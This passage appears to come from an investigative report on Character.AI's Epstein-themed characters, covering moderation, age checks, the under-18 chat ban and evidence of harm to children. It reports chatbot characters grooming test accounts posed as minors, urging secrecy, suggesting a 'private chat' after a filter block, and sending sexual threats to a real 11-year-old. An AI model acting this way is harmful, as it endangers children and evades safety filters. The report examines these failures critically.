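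Users could also report characters. Internet Matters, a British organization that advises parents on online safety, says the reporting screen offered a range of reasons and the company encouraged people to give specific examples. Reporting works best when a character offends the people who come across it. Most people who open a chat with "Bestie Epstein" have gone looking for something like it, and a child who likes the attention, or feels ashamed of the conversation, may not report it either.

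Finally, the company could remove a character and punish its creator. Demir's promise to *Metro* covered only the characters the newspaper had shared.

### Hundreds of thousands a day

Demir's statement began by explaining why some characters got through: "Users create hundreds of thousands of new Characters every day." The company had given Fortune (2025) the same explanation in March 2025.

People couldn't have checked all of these characters by hand. CNN (2025) put the company's staff at about 70 in July 2025. If users created 300,000 characters a day and all 70 employees spent eight hours a day reviewing them, each character would get less than seven seconds. Software must have made most of the decisions, even if the company hired outside moderators and Demir's figure includes characters that creators kept private.

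At this volume, even a small error rate in the review software produces many mistakes. Assuming again that there are 300,000 new characters a day, software that gets one in a thousand wrong would make 300 mistakes a day, or about 110,000 a year.

Most of those mistakes might be harmless characters wrongly rejected, though. Suppose that 1% of the new characters, or 3,000 a day, break the rules. At the same error rate, the review would wrongly reject 297 harmless characters a day and let through three that break the rules, which adds up to more than a thousand a year. The company has not published the real figures, so this only shows how such errors accumulate.

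One error in a thousand is also very optimistic. Wei and colleagues, who tested characters on 16 platforms, trained a program to predict which ones would give less safe answers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe characters it found with the share of its warnings that were correct, was 0.81. If both shares were 81%, the program would miss 570 of the 3,000 bad characters in the example every day. The comparison is rough because the program predicts unsafe answers, not violations of Character.AI's rules, but it suggests that a platform of this size will always host some characters it has banned.

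### A famous name

Demir's explanation is much weaker for Epstein, because a moderator can find the characters with his name in the title by searching for "Epstein" instead of reviewing all 300,000. TBIJ described "Bestie Epstein" as easy to find, and one person could have read the "around 20" characters in the February report in an afternoon. The company could have repeated the search every week with almost no effort.

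Some of the characters in the February report had altered spellings, which make any blocklist of names less effective. But "Bestie Epstein" was spelled normally, and so were "Jeffrey Epstein", "Epstein Island RPG" and "Ghislaine Maxwell", which Barrientos listed in March 2026. A blocklist containing the full names "Jeffrey Epstein" and "Ghislaine Maxwell" should have caught at least the two characters with those names.

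The company did seem to block other notorious names. In 2024 Gazetteer could not find a character named Adolf Hitler, or one of Elliot Rodger, who killed six people near the University of California, Santa Barbara. A character with a variant of Hitler's name was available, but the service filtered out almost all of its replies.

Perhaps nobody had put Epstein on the list. Or the company may have checked only new characters against it, although the scene "EPSTEIN 8TH MARCH" looks recent if its title is a date. The company may also have tolerated these characters until someone complained. Its quick removals make a deliberate policy of tolerance less likely, but a company that only wanted to avoid bad publicity would also have removed them quickly.

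Character.AI could have held every title containing "Epstein" until a person had reviewed it. A company might hesitate to block the surname outright, because a fan could reasonably write a character of Brian Epstein, who managed the Beatles. Blocking only "Jeffrey Epstein" would have missed "Bestie Epstein" and the island scenes. Human review would have delayed a few harmless characters, which seems acceptable.

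Character.AI could also sort at least some characters by type. Harrison Dupré reported in *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People* that the company appeared to block users under 18 from popular fictional characters and from characters of celebrities such as Musk and Selena Gomez while two lawsuits over the welfare of minors were pending. But these were some of the best-known characters on the site, and an Epstein persona with a few hundred interactions would have been easier to overlook.

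### Removal after a complaint

The company first took down Epstein characters in October 2024, a year before TBIJ's story. Gazetteer's article about them is undated, but it mentions that Brian Crecente, the founder of the gaming site Kotaku, had posted about a chatbot of his murdered niece, Jennifer, earlier the same Wednesday, which was 2 October. By Thursday afternoon, Character.AI had removed the Epstein characters, along with simulations of the Sandy Hook school shooting and of Combs's parties.

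Gazetteer had counted at least 16 characters based on the Sandy Hook gunman and 20 based on the man who attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas. At least six "Diddy party" characters had more than 600,000 chats between them. One of these continued a sexually threatening scene after a message about being underage. The company therefore had public warning of such replies about 17 months before an Epstein chatbot called age a social construct.

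Character.AI also quickly removed the chatbot of Jennifer Crecente. The company replied to her uncle that it had policies against impersonation, and it suspended the creator.

Other families had the same experience within weeks. BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai* describes chatbots that imitated two British teenagers: Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14 after viewing suicide material online, and Brianna Ghey, who was murdered by two teenagers in 2023. The foundation set up in Russell's memory called this an "utterly reprehensible failure of moderation". Character.AI deleted the chatbots after journalists alerted it.

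Futurism's *Kid-Friendly AI Platform Character.AI Is Hosting Pedophile Bots That Groom Users* (2024) reported numerous characters that seemed designed for role-play about child sexual abuse. Their subject made them recognizable even without a famous name.

The hardest case to excuse involves Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with Character.AI chatbots. His mother sued the company in October 2024, so it knew his name well and could have added it to its blocklist then. Five months later, her lawyers found characters imitating him on the site. Character.AI removed them and told Fortune that it was "constantly adding" to the blocklist.

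Barrientos writes that characters of Jimmy Savile and of murder victims also disappeared only after press attention. Savile was a British television presenter whose sexual abuse of hundreds of people, many of them children, became widely known after his death in 2011.

These cases can't show how well moderation worked overall, because reporters would have seen only the Epstein characters the company missed, however many it had stopped. The cases are much better evidence of what the company did after a warning. It removed the characters in the complaint, but in Epstein's case others kept turning up. Harrison Dupré, looking back after the bankruptcy, called the company's approach to safety "deeply reactive", and the record supports her on this point.

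### Disney's letter

Character.AI acted on a much larger scale when Disney complained. In September 2025 Disney sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, formally demanding that it stop using Disney's characters. OECD's *Disney Forces Character.AI to Remove Infringing Chatbots After Reports of Harm* (2025) collects news reports about the letter from 30 September. By the next day, Character.AI had said it had removed the characters.

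Disney complained about safety as well as copyright. In a passage that the Kentucky Attorney General quotes, it alleged that the chatbots were in some cases "sexually exploitive" and dangerous to children, and that they were damaging Disney's reputation.

Another mass deletion removed characters from *Harry Potter*, *Game of Thrones*, the DC comics and *Looney Tunes*, all connected to film rights held by Warner Bros. Discovery. Some had millions of chats, and their fans complained loudly. Futurism asked whether Warner Bros. had requested the deletion, but the company did not answer directly.

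Character.AI could find and remove whole families of characters, even when doing so angered its users. Removing the Epstein characters would have taken less work and upset far fewer people. Legal risk probably explains the difference. A studio can sue for copyright infringement and has lawyers who look for it, while Epstein's victims own no rights in his name. Disney may also have made the work easier by supplying a list of titles, although a list of Epstein characters would not have been hard to make.

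### A search of five platforms

*Character Flaws* (2025), by Graphika, a company that analyzes online networks, gives some idea of how common such characters were across the industry. Graphika searched Character.AI and four competitors (SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI) for characters active as of 31 January 2025, using keywords for three categories: sexualized minors, eating disorders or self-harm, and violent extremism. Its analysts also studied the most popular posts in eight Reddit forums, archived 4chan discussions and public Discord servers to see how creators worked together.

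The analysts found more than 10,000 chatbots that presented sexualized minors or offered role-play about them. Nearly all were on Chub AI, where they counted 7,140 labeled as sexualized girls and about 4,000 labeled as underage and capable of abuse scenarios. The other four platforms together had a little over 100. The analysts relied on labels and descriptions and did not talk to these characters, so the count doesn't measure what the models would have written.

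Extremist characters were rarer, with no more than 50 on any platform. The total across all five platforms included six Hitler characters. The same search found one Epstein character, whose scenario invited the user to his island and mentioned "young girls". Graphika doesn't make clear which platform hosted it.

The difference between this one character and the "around 20" of February 2026 doesn't show that the number grew twentyfold. Graphika was looking for extremists and seems to have come across Epstein by accident. Character.AI had also removed some Epstein characters less than four months earlier. The study predates the under-18 chat ban and the release of the Epstein files, but it shows that the island scenario already existed.

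### Should anyone be allowed to write an Epstein character?

There are good reasons not to ban every character based on a criminal. A satirist might write an Epstein who keeps reminding his powerful friends how well they knew him. A student could question a historical version about the 2008 plea deal, and an adult might want to write a story in which a survivor confronts him. Novels and films often portray abusers. Despite their alarming results, Wei and colleagues did not want platforms to eliminate every unsafe conversation, because fiction with only inoffensive characters "would lack depth".

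Role-play can also matter to the people who do it. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, Bhat's survey of 344 Character.AI users, describes such platforms as places where people can explore their identity and express themselves, but which can also foster dependence. Those benefits are a reason to protect role-play in general, but the survey provides little evidence on whether anyone needs an Epstein character for it.

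Gabrielle Shaw of the National Association for People Abused in Childhood argued that chatbots of real abusers "make a joke of serious sexual crimes and retraumatize survivors". A novel about Epstein could also hurt survivors, but a chatbot is more dangerous because it can address a 14-year-old by name, ask for her secrets and adjust its next sentence to her answer. A rule could target this interaction without banning the subject.

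JanitorAI, another chatbot platform, allows critical exploration of real atrocities but forbids bots that romanticize, parody or trivialize them. It also bans depictions of real crime victims, even as satire. An Epstein island game would probably break these rules, but so would a good satire, and the ban on victims would also exclude an Anne Frank bot written for a history lesson. A separate rule permits bots of celebrities but not of private individuals. That rule would protect Jennifer Crecente's family but still allow Epstein bots, because he was famous. Having written rules also doesn't ensure that they are enforced, and JanitorAI was one of the platforms where Graphika found bots depicting sexualized minors.

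Cantina's *Community Guidelines and Policies* permit parodies of public figures if the bot's name, description or behavior makes clear that it is not the real person. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* also takes parody, satire and fame into account. Such rules are suited to preventing deception, but applied to Epstein bots they would remove a serious historical portrait that lacked the right label and allow an obvious parody that flirted with children.

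A seemingly simpler rule, banning characters of convicted sex offenders, would block the student's interview with Epstein and any character written to teach teenagers how groomers talk. It also would not cover Savile, who died without being convicted.

The most promising distinction is between portraying an abuser and simulating abuse of the user. A moderator could start by checking what role the opening message gives the user. The character is a portrayal if the user plays a journalist interviewing Epstein in prison, but the scene is set up to simulate abuse if the user plays a girl who has just arrived on the island. Moderators could also use this test to catch abusive characters with invented names, which a blocklist of real people would miss.

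It could still wrongly remove a scene that a survivor had written to rehearse saying no, or serious adult fiction told from a victim's point of view. It would also pass a character that had a harmless greeting but began flirting ten messages later, so the company would have to check conversations too, where it is difficult to tell a user from the role they are playing.

A platform for verified adults could reasonably accept more of the second kind of mistake to avoid the first. Graphika found that even in Reddit communities devoted to explicit chatbots, people agreed that minors should be kept off such platforms. Character.AI had built its audience among teenagers, so it had much less reason to give an Epstein character the benefit of the doubt.

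## How the platform established age and what minors could still see

Until late 2025, Character.AI relied mostly on users to state their own age. It then barred minors from open-ended chat and began estimating which users were minors. But an account registered to a 15-year-old could still display the opening message of an Epstein character.

### A date of birth

The minimum age was 13, or 16 in the European Union, according to Internet Matters' guide for parents, *What is Character AI?* A child who enters a lower age at sign-up gets an error notice and can't try again, so *Metro*'s tester probably entered the age of nine somewhere other than the sign-up page. A child who enters an age from 13 to 17 gets an account without any check.

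The app stores added little protection. Apple rated the app 17+, but eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* notes that Apple's age checks worked only if parental controls were on.

Children also had a reason to lie about their age. Before the ban, a 12-year-old who told the truth got no account, and a 14-year-old got the more restricted model. After the ban, a 14-year-old who told the truth couldn't chat at all, which was a stronger reason to lie.

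The company based its count of 2.1 million minors' accounts in the United States on these declarations. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general thought the company had probably misclassified many other minors' data as adult data.

SiliconANGLE (2025) expected the service to lose about 10% of its 20 million users because of the ban, a figure that may be based on the ages users declared. Futurism reported that one user who objected to the ban wrote that most users were "likely under 18". That was a guess, but the true share of minors was probably higher than the declared ages showed.

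Character.AI could have looked for evidence of users' ages beyond the sign-up form. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a Georgetown study of Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI, identifies five age-related practices that could show whether a platform knows a user is a minor. One is looking for age-related data in the traffic between the user's device and the service. Users also sometimes gave their ages in conversation, as the reporters did.

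### The under-18 chat ban

When Character.AI announced the ban on 29 October 2025, it immediately limited minors to two hours a day of open-ended chat, in which users can write whatever they like and the model continues the conversation. It said the limit would shrink until the ban took full effect by 25 November, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025).

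Character.AI said that reporters and regulators had raised questions about what teenagers might encounter. It also cited how such chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly", SiliconANGLE reported. The second reason applies to a harmless French tutor character as much as to an Epstein character, and the ban covered both.

The ban began in the United States on 24 November and then spread to other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025) found that only American accounts were getting the new age check a day later. eSafety's guide to the app, *Character.AI*, dates the ban to 25 November, but the regulator later reported that Character.AI ended chat for Australian minors in early 2026. If the ban also reached Britain late, then even if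 *Metro* ran its test in December or January, the result would not necessarily show that the ban had failed.

No court or regulator had ordered the ban. In October 2026, the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warned that a buyer of the company could reverse the ban.

### Estimating age

The company introduced an in-house model to estimate the ages of new and existing users. The model used the types of characters they chose and other data from the site or third parties, according to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a copy of a report by The Verge. Anand, the chief executive, said the tool also analyzed users' chats, Futurism reported.

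If the system predicted that a user was under 18, it moved them to the restricted version of the service. To return to the full version, they had to prove they were adults through Persona, an identity-verification company. PiunikaWeb reported that Persona asked for a selfie first, then a government ID if the selfie was inconclusive.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a similar system for ChatGPT. Its signals include the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, how they use the service over time, and their stated age. An account that is inactive on weekday mornings and active after four might belong to a student, but it could also belong to a teacher.

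Such estimates can be wrong. A new account has almost no behavior to analyze, so a child who lies about their age at sign-up may be able to chat for a while before the system has much data. Adults who write high school romances may look like teenagers. A child who seeks out an Epstein character may look older than they are, because that choice doesn't suggest a child.

Persona can also estimate age from a selfie, which doesn't require data on past behavior, and can combine this with *liveness detection*, a check that a real person is in front of the camera. But people look much the same just before and after turning 18, so errors are hard to avoid among users of about that age. Persona's *Verifying Age* acknowledges that no single technology is perfectly accurate for everyone, and recommends asking for ID only when necessary. An ID gives an exact date of birth, but some adults don't have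 an ID or won't send it to a chatbot company's contractor.

On 17 November 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that some adults had received warnings that they would lose access to chat, but could find no way to verify their age. Logging out, clearing their data and updating the app had not helped. The company was introducing the age check gradually, according to a support article that a community moderator pointed them to.

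It is less clear how well the system stopped children. In January 2026 the Kentucky Attorney General alleged that they could still easily reach open-ended chats by giving a false birthdate. Internet Matters writes in its undated guide that users have to take a selfie before they can chat. If the company asked only suspected minors for a selfie, as PiunikaWeb's account suggests, a child with a false birthdate could have chatted until the model flagged the account. The guide may describe a later or British version of the check.

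### How many people it would get wrong

Suppose that Character.AI has 21 million users, including 2.1 million minors, and that its software recognizes 90% of the minors but also flags 5% of the adults as minors. The totals are close to the number of American accounts, but the error rates are invented.

The software would miss 210,000 minors, who could go on chatting. It would correctly flag 1.89 million minors, but it would also send 945,000 of the 18.9 million adults to an identity check, so one in three flagged users would be an adult.

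The company could wrongly flag fewer adults by requiring stronger evidence before flagging anyone, but the software would then miss more minors. For example, it might wrongly flag 2% of adults and recognize 80% of minors, which would send 378,000 adults to an identity check and miss 420,000 minors.

The real task is harder, because the 2.1 million minors in the company's records had already declared their age, and the software is needed to find minors who claimed to be adults. If there were a million of them among the other 18.9 million users, software with the original error rates would catch 900,000 and miss 100,000. It would also wrongly flag 895,000 adults, almost as many as the minors it caught. Many accounts are inactive, so the actual numbers would be smaller, but the proportions could be similar.

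### What a minor could still see

After the ban, minors could still generate images, with safety limits, and reread old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. They could also use Stories, in which the user chooses how the characters and plot develop. The Kentucky Attorney General alleged that Stories let minors set up scenarios involving violence and explicit relationships.

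Barrientos described screenshots from "Epstein Island Adventure" to support the claim that youth accounts could still read scene descriptions and generate images in March 2026. The screenshots showed restrained figures alongside political characters. The "minors" in the screenshots were more likely test accounts than real children.

The Internet Matters guide confirms part of this. It says that characters and scenes depicting Epstein and Maxwell were still on the site after the ban, and that under-18s could read the characters' opening messages, some of which contained disturbing scenarios. The search function did not seem to filter words at all. But the guide does not mention minors generating images, and says they could use only existing scenes and videos. EMARKETER supports the claim that minors had image tools, so the island pictures are the only detail for which Barrientos is the sole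 source.

A chat ban doesn't stop minors from reading opening messages or scene descriptions, because users can read both without chatting. Even a perfect age check wouldn't stop them if the site showed this text to users it knew were minors. To prevent that, Character.AI would have had to hide the characters from minors or remove the text.

Character.AI had already claimed to limit teenagers to a narrower set of characters. Either that set included the Epstein characters, or teenagers could see them but not chat with them.

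An opening message can frighten a child or make abuse look like a joke, but it is less dangerous than a conversation because it can't respond to the child. It is also easier to moderate because a reviewer can read the finished text before any child does. Image tools are harder to control because each request can produce something new.

Minors who had talked to an Epstein character before the ban might also have been able to reread those conversations. That would not apply to "Bestie Epstein", because users lost their chat histories with characters the company removed for breaking its rules.

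### The Australian findings

In March 2026 eSafety, the Australian regulator, published its findings on Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. It had sent the companies notices on 16 October 2025 requiring them to describe the safeguards they had in place between July and September, before the chat ban. The regulator relied on their answers and did not test the chatbots. The companies' admissions are more convincing than their assurances, because a company has little reason to invent a gap in its own safeguards.

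eSafety concluded that none of the four had robust age assurance. They relied on app store ratings, users' own declarations or both. The regulator also surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 in 2026, and found that 8% had used an AI companion at some point. That would be about 200,000 children nationwide.

| Service | Children aged 10 to 17 who had ever used it | What it did about users below its minimum age | Trust and safety staff |
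|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 5% | Permanent ban or suspension | 37 |
| Chai | 1% | Nothing | 6.5 |
| Chub AI | 0.4% | Permanent ban or suspension | 0 |
| Nomi | 0.3% | Permanent ban or suspension | 0 |

Character.AI had the most safety staff, with 37, but eSafety still considered the number limited for a service of its size. Only 16 were moderators, and 11 of those were contractors.

In those three months, Character.AI received 1,527 user reports about child sexual exploitation and abuse that it confirmed as violations of its rules, and another 3,164 about pornography. Its problem with sexual content therefore went far beyond Epstein characters. The equivalent figures for Chai were eight and 504, but Character.AI had more users and may have been better at handling reports, so the difference doesn't show that it was more dangerous.

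In its answers, Character.AI also said it had screened its teen model's training data for child abuse, self-harm and pornography, and that all but one of its other in-house models used the same data. The teen version must therefore have differed mainly in its later training, its filters and its selection of characters.

The OECD's *AI Companion Chatbots Expose Australian Children to Harmful Content*, an AI-generated summary, describes the harms to children as "realized and documented". This overstates the regulator's findings, which cover missing safeguards and how many children used the services, but not how many were harmed.

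Some of the companies changed their services after eSafety contacted them. Chub AI withdrew from Australia, and Chai ended free access there. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026.

### Privacy and exclusion

Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, called the company's plan for age verification "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Others object to age verification even when a company explains it. In *age assurance*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick concluded that "there is no safe age verification" after reporting in September 2026 that a breach at a verification company had exposed 153 million scans of driver's licenses.

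The usual solution is to ask for a selfie first, so that few people have to send an ID. This helps, but in the example above the company would still ask almost a million adults for a selfie. Estimating age from behavior avoids the need for documents, but requires software to analyze private conversations. Those conversations were already sensitive. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that during the bankruptcy, Character.AI put users' chat logs up for sale along with their location information and "risk scores".

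Bot Mutiny reported that attorneys general raised privacy concerns about the sale but wanted any buyer to use age checks that did not rely only on declared birthdates. These demands are compatible if the checks collect little data and the company deletes it quickly.

Many self-described minors reacted to the ban with sadness and anger. Some blamed the developers or worried parents, and one blamed other teenagers for not having "interacted with AI normally", Futurism reported. Their complaint was reasonable, because the ban took away language practice and games along with abusive characters. It also gave teenagers who were emotionally attached to a chatbot less than four weeks to adjust. The company offered videos, stories and streams instead, but these don't do much for someone who mainly wanted to talk.

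Lawyers for affected families disagreed about how much the ban achieved. Matthew Bergman said it was the only time in 30 years of litigation that he had seen a company "take responsibility in this manner". Meetali Jain argued that the ban did not change the incentives behind the product, and that adults were vulnerable to manipulation too.

### The move to smaller services

Another objection is that the ban pushed teenagers toward worse services. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms. Many required only a ticked box as proof of age, and some offered characters built around incest, coercion or self-harm.

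After the ban, teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, and developers went there to find users. Dennis Colley launched a service called HereHaven in January 2026 and said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on people leaving Character.AI. He described his core users as "16 to 25, give or take". Minh Luong gained the first 10,000 users of his platform, OpenCharacter, by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. OpenCharacter collected no data on age and let users connect models without safety guardrails.

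Privacy could also be worse on these sites. Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks and could read every conversation on it, although the site told users their chats were encrypted. A teenager who left Character.AI to avoid showing an ID might reveal much more to another site's operator.

The investigation shows that developers recruited Character.AI's former users, but not how many minors moved to their services. Seewa AI had about 400 users. OpenCharacter had 100,000, according to Luong. Even if all of them had been minors from Character.AI, they would have been less than 5% of the 2.1 million accounts with a declared age under 18. Others may have joined larger uncensored services or stopped using companion chatbots. The ban could therefore have protected most teenagers while leaving a determined minority worse off.

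Cristina López G, who co-wrote Graphika's report on harmful chatbots, doubted that banning small sites one by one would achieve much, because "you don't eliminate demand". Kidron wanted safety rules that chatbots would have to meet before release, as toys and medicines do. Such rules would answer the objection better than letting teenagers back onto Character.AI, if regulators could enforce them against services run by one person.

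Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania with his wife, said stronger age verification would drive users away. He had raised his app's declared minimum age from 13 to 16. His worry is a good reason to require age checks of all such services at once, since a service that introduces them alone will lose users to the others.

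## What is known about harm

No published source identifies a child harmed by an Epstein character. The people who tested those characters were adults posing as children, and the children whose families blame Character.AI for an injury or a death were talking to other characters. Evidence about harm therefore has to come from other characters on the site. That evidence is good on whether characters behaved like groomers when a user gave a child's age, weaker on how many real children encountered this behavior, and weakest on whether it injured them.

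### Fifty hours on children's accounts

The largest test, ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, appeared in September 2025, a month before TBIJ's story about "Bestie Epstein". Adult researchers from that nonprofit and another, Heat Initiative, posed as five invented children aged 12 to 15. They registered each account with the child's age, except for 12-year-old "Olivia", whom they registered as 13, the site's minimum age. They also mentioned the child's age within the first five minutes of each conversation.

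TBIJ's test did not show whether a teenager who registered with their real age would have received safer replies. In this test, the company had the user's age from both the account and the chat, and it had been using its more restricted model for teenagers since December 2024.

In about 50 hours with 50 characters, the researchers logged 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. They classed 296 of these (44%) as grooming or sexual exploitation. The rest were emotional manipulation (173), violence or self-harm (98), risks to mental health (58), and racism or hate speech (44). Characters with adult personas flirted with the supposed children, told them their relationship was special, and suggested hiding it from their parents.

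A 21-year-old artist character told "Olivia" that "age is just a number" six months before reporters published an Epstein character's remark about a social construct. Futurism reported that a character of the singer Chappell Roan used almost the same phrase with a 14-year-old. Characters without a notorious name or a villain's persona evidently made this kind of excuse too, so removing every Epstein character would have left most of the problem in place.

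The researchers chose characters that would appeal to each invented child and had at least 5,000 interactions. Many were ordinary, such as Eeyore, Han Solo and a homework helper, but others, such as "Enticed Stepsister" and "ISFP boyfriend", had names that suggested romance. After 15 minutes with each character, the researchers dropped the 24 that gave dull or repetitive replies and continued with the 26 that asked questions and offered ideas. The first round took 12.5 hours, and the remaining time, about three-quarters of the total, went to characters picked for being lively. The rate therefore doesn't describe an average character, though children probably spend more time with lively ones too.

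The testers also steered some of the conversations. In the one with the artist, the tester proposed going further. But the art teacher character, who was 34 in the story, offered "Olivia" a private lesson, swore her to secrecy and hinted at feelings for someone at the school before the tester said that she had a crush on him. The groups don't say how many of the 669 replies followed a suggestion from a tester.

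This matters for the rate, but much less for judging a reply, because an adult has to refuse a 12-year-old even if she seems willing. The tester had told the artist character her age.

The researchers counted each harmful reply separately, so one long flirtatious conversation could add dozens to the total. Their list of grooming behaviors included sexual activity and secrecy, but also excessive praise, cuddling and picking someone up. Read literally, the list could include innocent scenes, such as a superhero carrying a child out of a burning building. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan, helped define the categories, but the groups don't describe any independent check of how their researchers applied them. The groups also wanted Character.AI limited to adults, which may have encouraged them to count more replies as harmful. They published the full transcripts, so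 anyone can recount the total.

Jerry Ruoti, then the company's head of trust and safety, said that this kind of testing "does not mirror typical user behavior". He was probably right, and the result does not show that an average teenager met harmful content every four and a half minutes. But even if half of the 296 grooming replies were too mild to count, the researchers would have received one about every 20 minutes on accounts that the company knew belonged to minors.

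Filters stopped some of the sexual scenes. After one block, the artist character urged "Olivia" to move to a "private chat", although their chat was already private. The groups compare this to predators drawing children away from monitored services. The move would have served no purpose, so the model was probably continuing a pattern from its training material. In another conversation, a therapist character asked a tester her age, and a filter stopped her from typing "13".

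### Two other tests

The *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, records more refusals, with characters turning down many sexual prompts from accounts modeled on teenagers. The testers still obtained sexual role-play from other characters, and some found the protections much weaker in spoken conversations. The assessment gives no count of refusals. It rates the risk to minors as unacceptable but also mentions possible benefits, including creative writing and a chance to talk through problems with friends.

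Futurism's 2024 test predates the teen model, so it is mainly of historical interest. Reporters posing as a 15-year-old talked to "Anderley", a character whose public profile mentioned "pedophilic and abusive tendencies" and which had logged more than 1,400 conversations. The chatbot called the supposed girl mature for her age, said the age difference didn't matter, asked her to keep their conversations secret, and then became sexually explicit. Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a Purdue University professor who studies online sex offenders, reviewed the logs and called this "definitely grooming behavior".

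The reporters chose characters with alarming profiles, so their findings show what the site would host but not what a teenager would usually come across. The company said it had removed the characters they reported, but one stayed online until Futurism asked again.

### Real children

The Washington Post's *Her daughter was unraveling, and she didn't know why* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a child who met such behavior. The girl, whom the newspaper calls "R", started using Character.AI in June 2024 at age 11, two years below the minimum age. She began her chats with remarks such as "What's up? I'm bored", and her mother thought she had just wanted to play a game.

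Within just over two months, several conversations had turned threatening. When R refused sex, a character named "Mafia Husband" told her she had no choice. Another, "School Bully", described a group of boys assaulting her. R told "School Bully" she had attempted suicide, and she acted out a suicide with a third character, "Best Friend".

R's mother found the chats and thought an adult predator had written them. She contacted the police, and a detective told her the messages came from a chatbot. The Post reviewed screenshots, some of which showed the company's notice that a reply had not met its guidelines. There is good evidence, then, that R received these messages. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, also lists the case, but it relies on the Post's article and so isn't separate confirmation.

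The evidence that the chats injured R comes mostly from her mother. She said that R became withdrawn that summer, cried at night, had panic attacks and said she didn't want to exist. R had not struggled with her mental health before. When her parents and pediatrician told her they had seen the chats, she went pale and started to shake. With therapy, she improved through the autumn and winter of 2024, and a year later her mother thought she was doing well.

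The timing and R's fear when her parents mentioned the chats are both consistent with the chats having hurt her. But she had also been secretly using TikTok and Snapchat, and the Post cites no clinical finding about the cause. Her recovery doesn't establish the cause either, because she got therapy and much closer attention from her parents at about the same time. It is still reasonable to think that months of threats and sexual coercion contributed to the 11-year-old's panic, though how much is unknown.

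Other cases are less well documented. Elizabeth Malesa, a psychologist in Maryland, told the Post about a 13-year-old patient who asked a companion app harmless questions about his sexual and gender identity. The conversation soon turned sexual, and he kept going out of curiosity until his mother noticed. The Post doesn't name the app. Common Sense Media mentions a girl whose parents say Character.AI exposed her to sexualized conversations from about age nine.

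These stories don't show how many children had such conversations. eSafety's published totals of user reports don't either, because they don't separate children from adults.

### Why an Epstein case might not have surfaced

Relatively few children can have talked to the Epstein characters. The March coverage gave interaction counts for three of them, totaling about 17,000. If each interaction was one message and a typical user sent 20, about 850 people used them. About 85 of those people were children if one in ten was a minor, as in the company's American account records. If each interaction was a whole conversation with a different person, the same share gives 1,700 children. Both estimates depend on guesses and leave out other Epstein characters, but they are small compared with the millions of minors with accounts.

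A child who was upset by such a character might also never have told anyone. R dismissed her own conversations as "just chats" when her mother asked, and her mother found them only by searching R's phone.

The company's chat logs could show whether registered minors talked to Epstein characters and what the characters wrote back. Those logs are part of the bankruptcy sale, which 42 attorneys general oppose on privacy grounds, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026). Until someone can examine the logs safely, the lack of a known victim is only weak evidence that no one was harmed.

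### The deaths of Juliana Peralta and Sewell Setzer III

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. She had confided in a character based on Hero, from the video game *Omori*. According to Leogrande's *The Quiet Dangers of Character AI*, CBS's *60 Minutes* examined chat logs in which she told a character dozens of times that she felt suicidal. Her parents say that the character never directed her to crisis resources and that other characters sent her sexually explicit messages.

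If the logs are complete, they contain repeated warnings that should have led to an offer of help. They can't show whether Juliana would have lived if she had received one. They also don't show that the character caused her suicidal thoughts, since she may have turned to it because she already had them.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024, although Harrison Dupré gives the month as April. He had spent months in intimate conversations with characters, including one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, repeatedly took away his phone, but he logged in on her work computer and Kindle, according to ABA Journal. She learned what he had been writing only after his death, when a detective called her.

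His chats show a strong attachment. Shortly before he died, the Daenerys character asked him to "come home to me as soon as possible", the Post reported. Garcia's lawsuit alleged that his conversations on the site amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and that the platform caused his breakdown and death. Common Sense Media states as fact that a character encouraged him to take his own life, but the evidence doesn't establish this. "Come home" can be read that way, especially after a boy has mentioned suicide, but it also fits an ordinary romantic role-play in which the chatbot no longer responded to the danger.

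Garcia and the company have since settled, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), so no trial tested what caused Sewell's death. Suicide usually has several causes, and a character could have made a crisis worse without starting it, by encouraging a child to withdraw from other people or just by replying as if nothing were wrong.

Both deaths occurred before the company introduced its teen model. The cases are also only partly comparable to the Epstein tests, because published accounts of the tests don't mention a long attachment or talk of suicide. The two cases show how much a character can matter to a teenager, which is a reason to take shorter abusive exchanges seriously, but they don't show that a few messages from an Epstein character would have had similar effects.

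### Studies of companion chatbots

Companion chatbots have been popular for only a few years, and researchers know little about their effects on children. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for a Virginia legislative commission on technology, found limited scientific evidence on minors. It described growing evidence linking chatbot use to emotional harm, but little that could establish cause and effect across a population. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, similarly found that researchers had documented dependence and the displacement of human contact in some groups but had not measured how much chatbots caused them overall.

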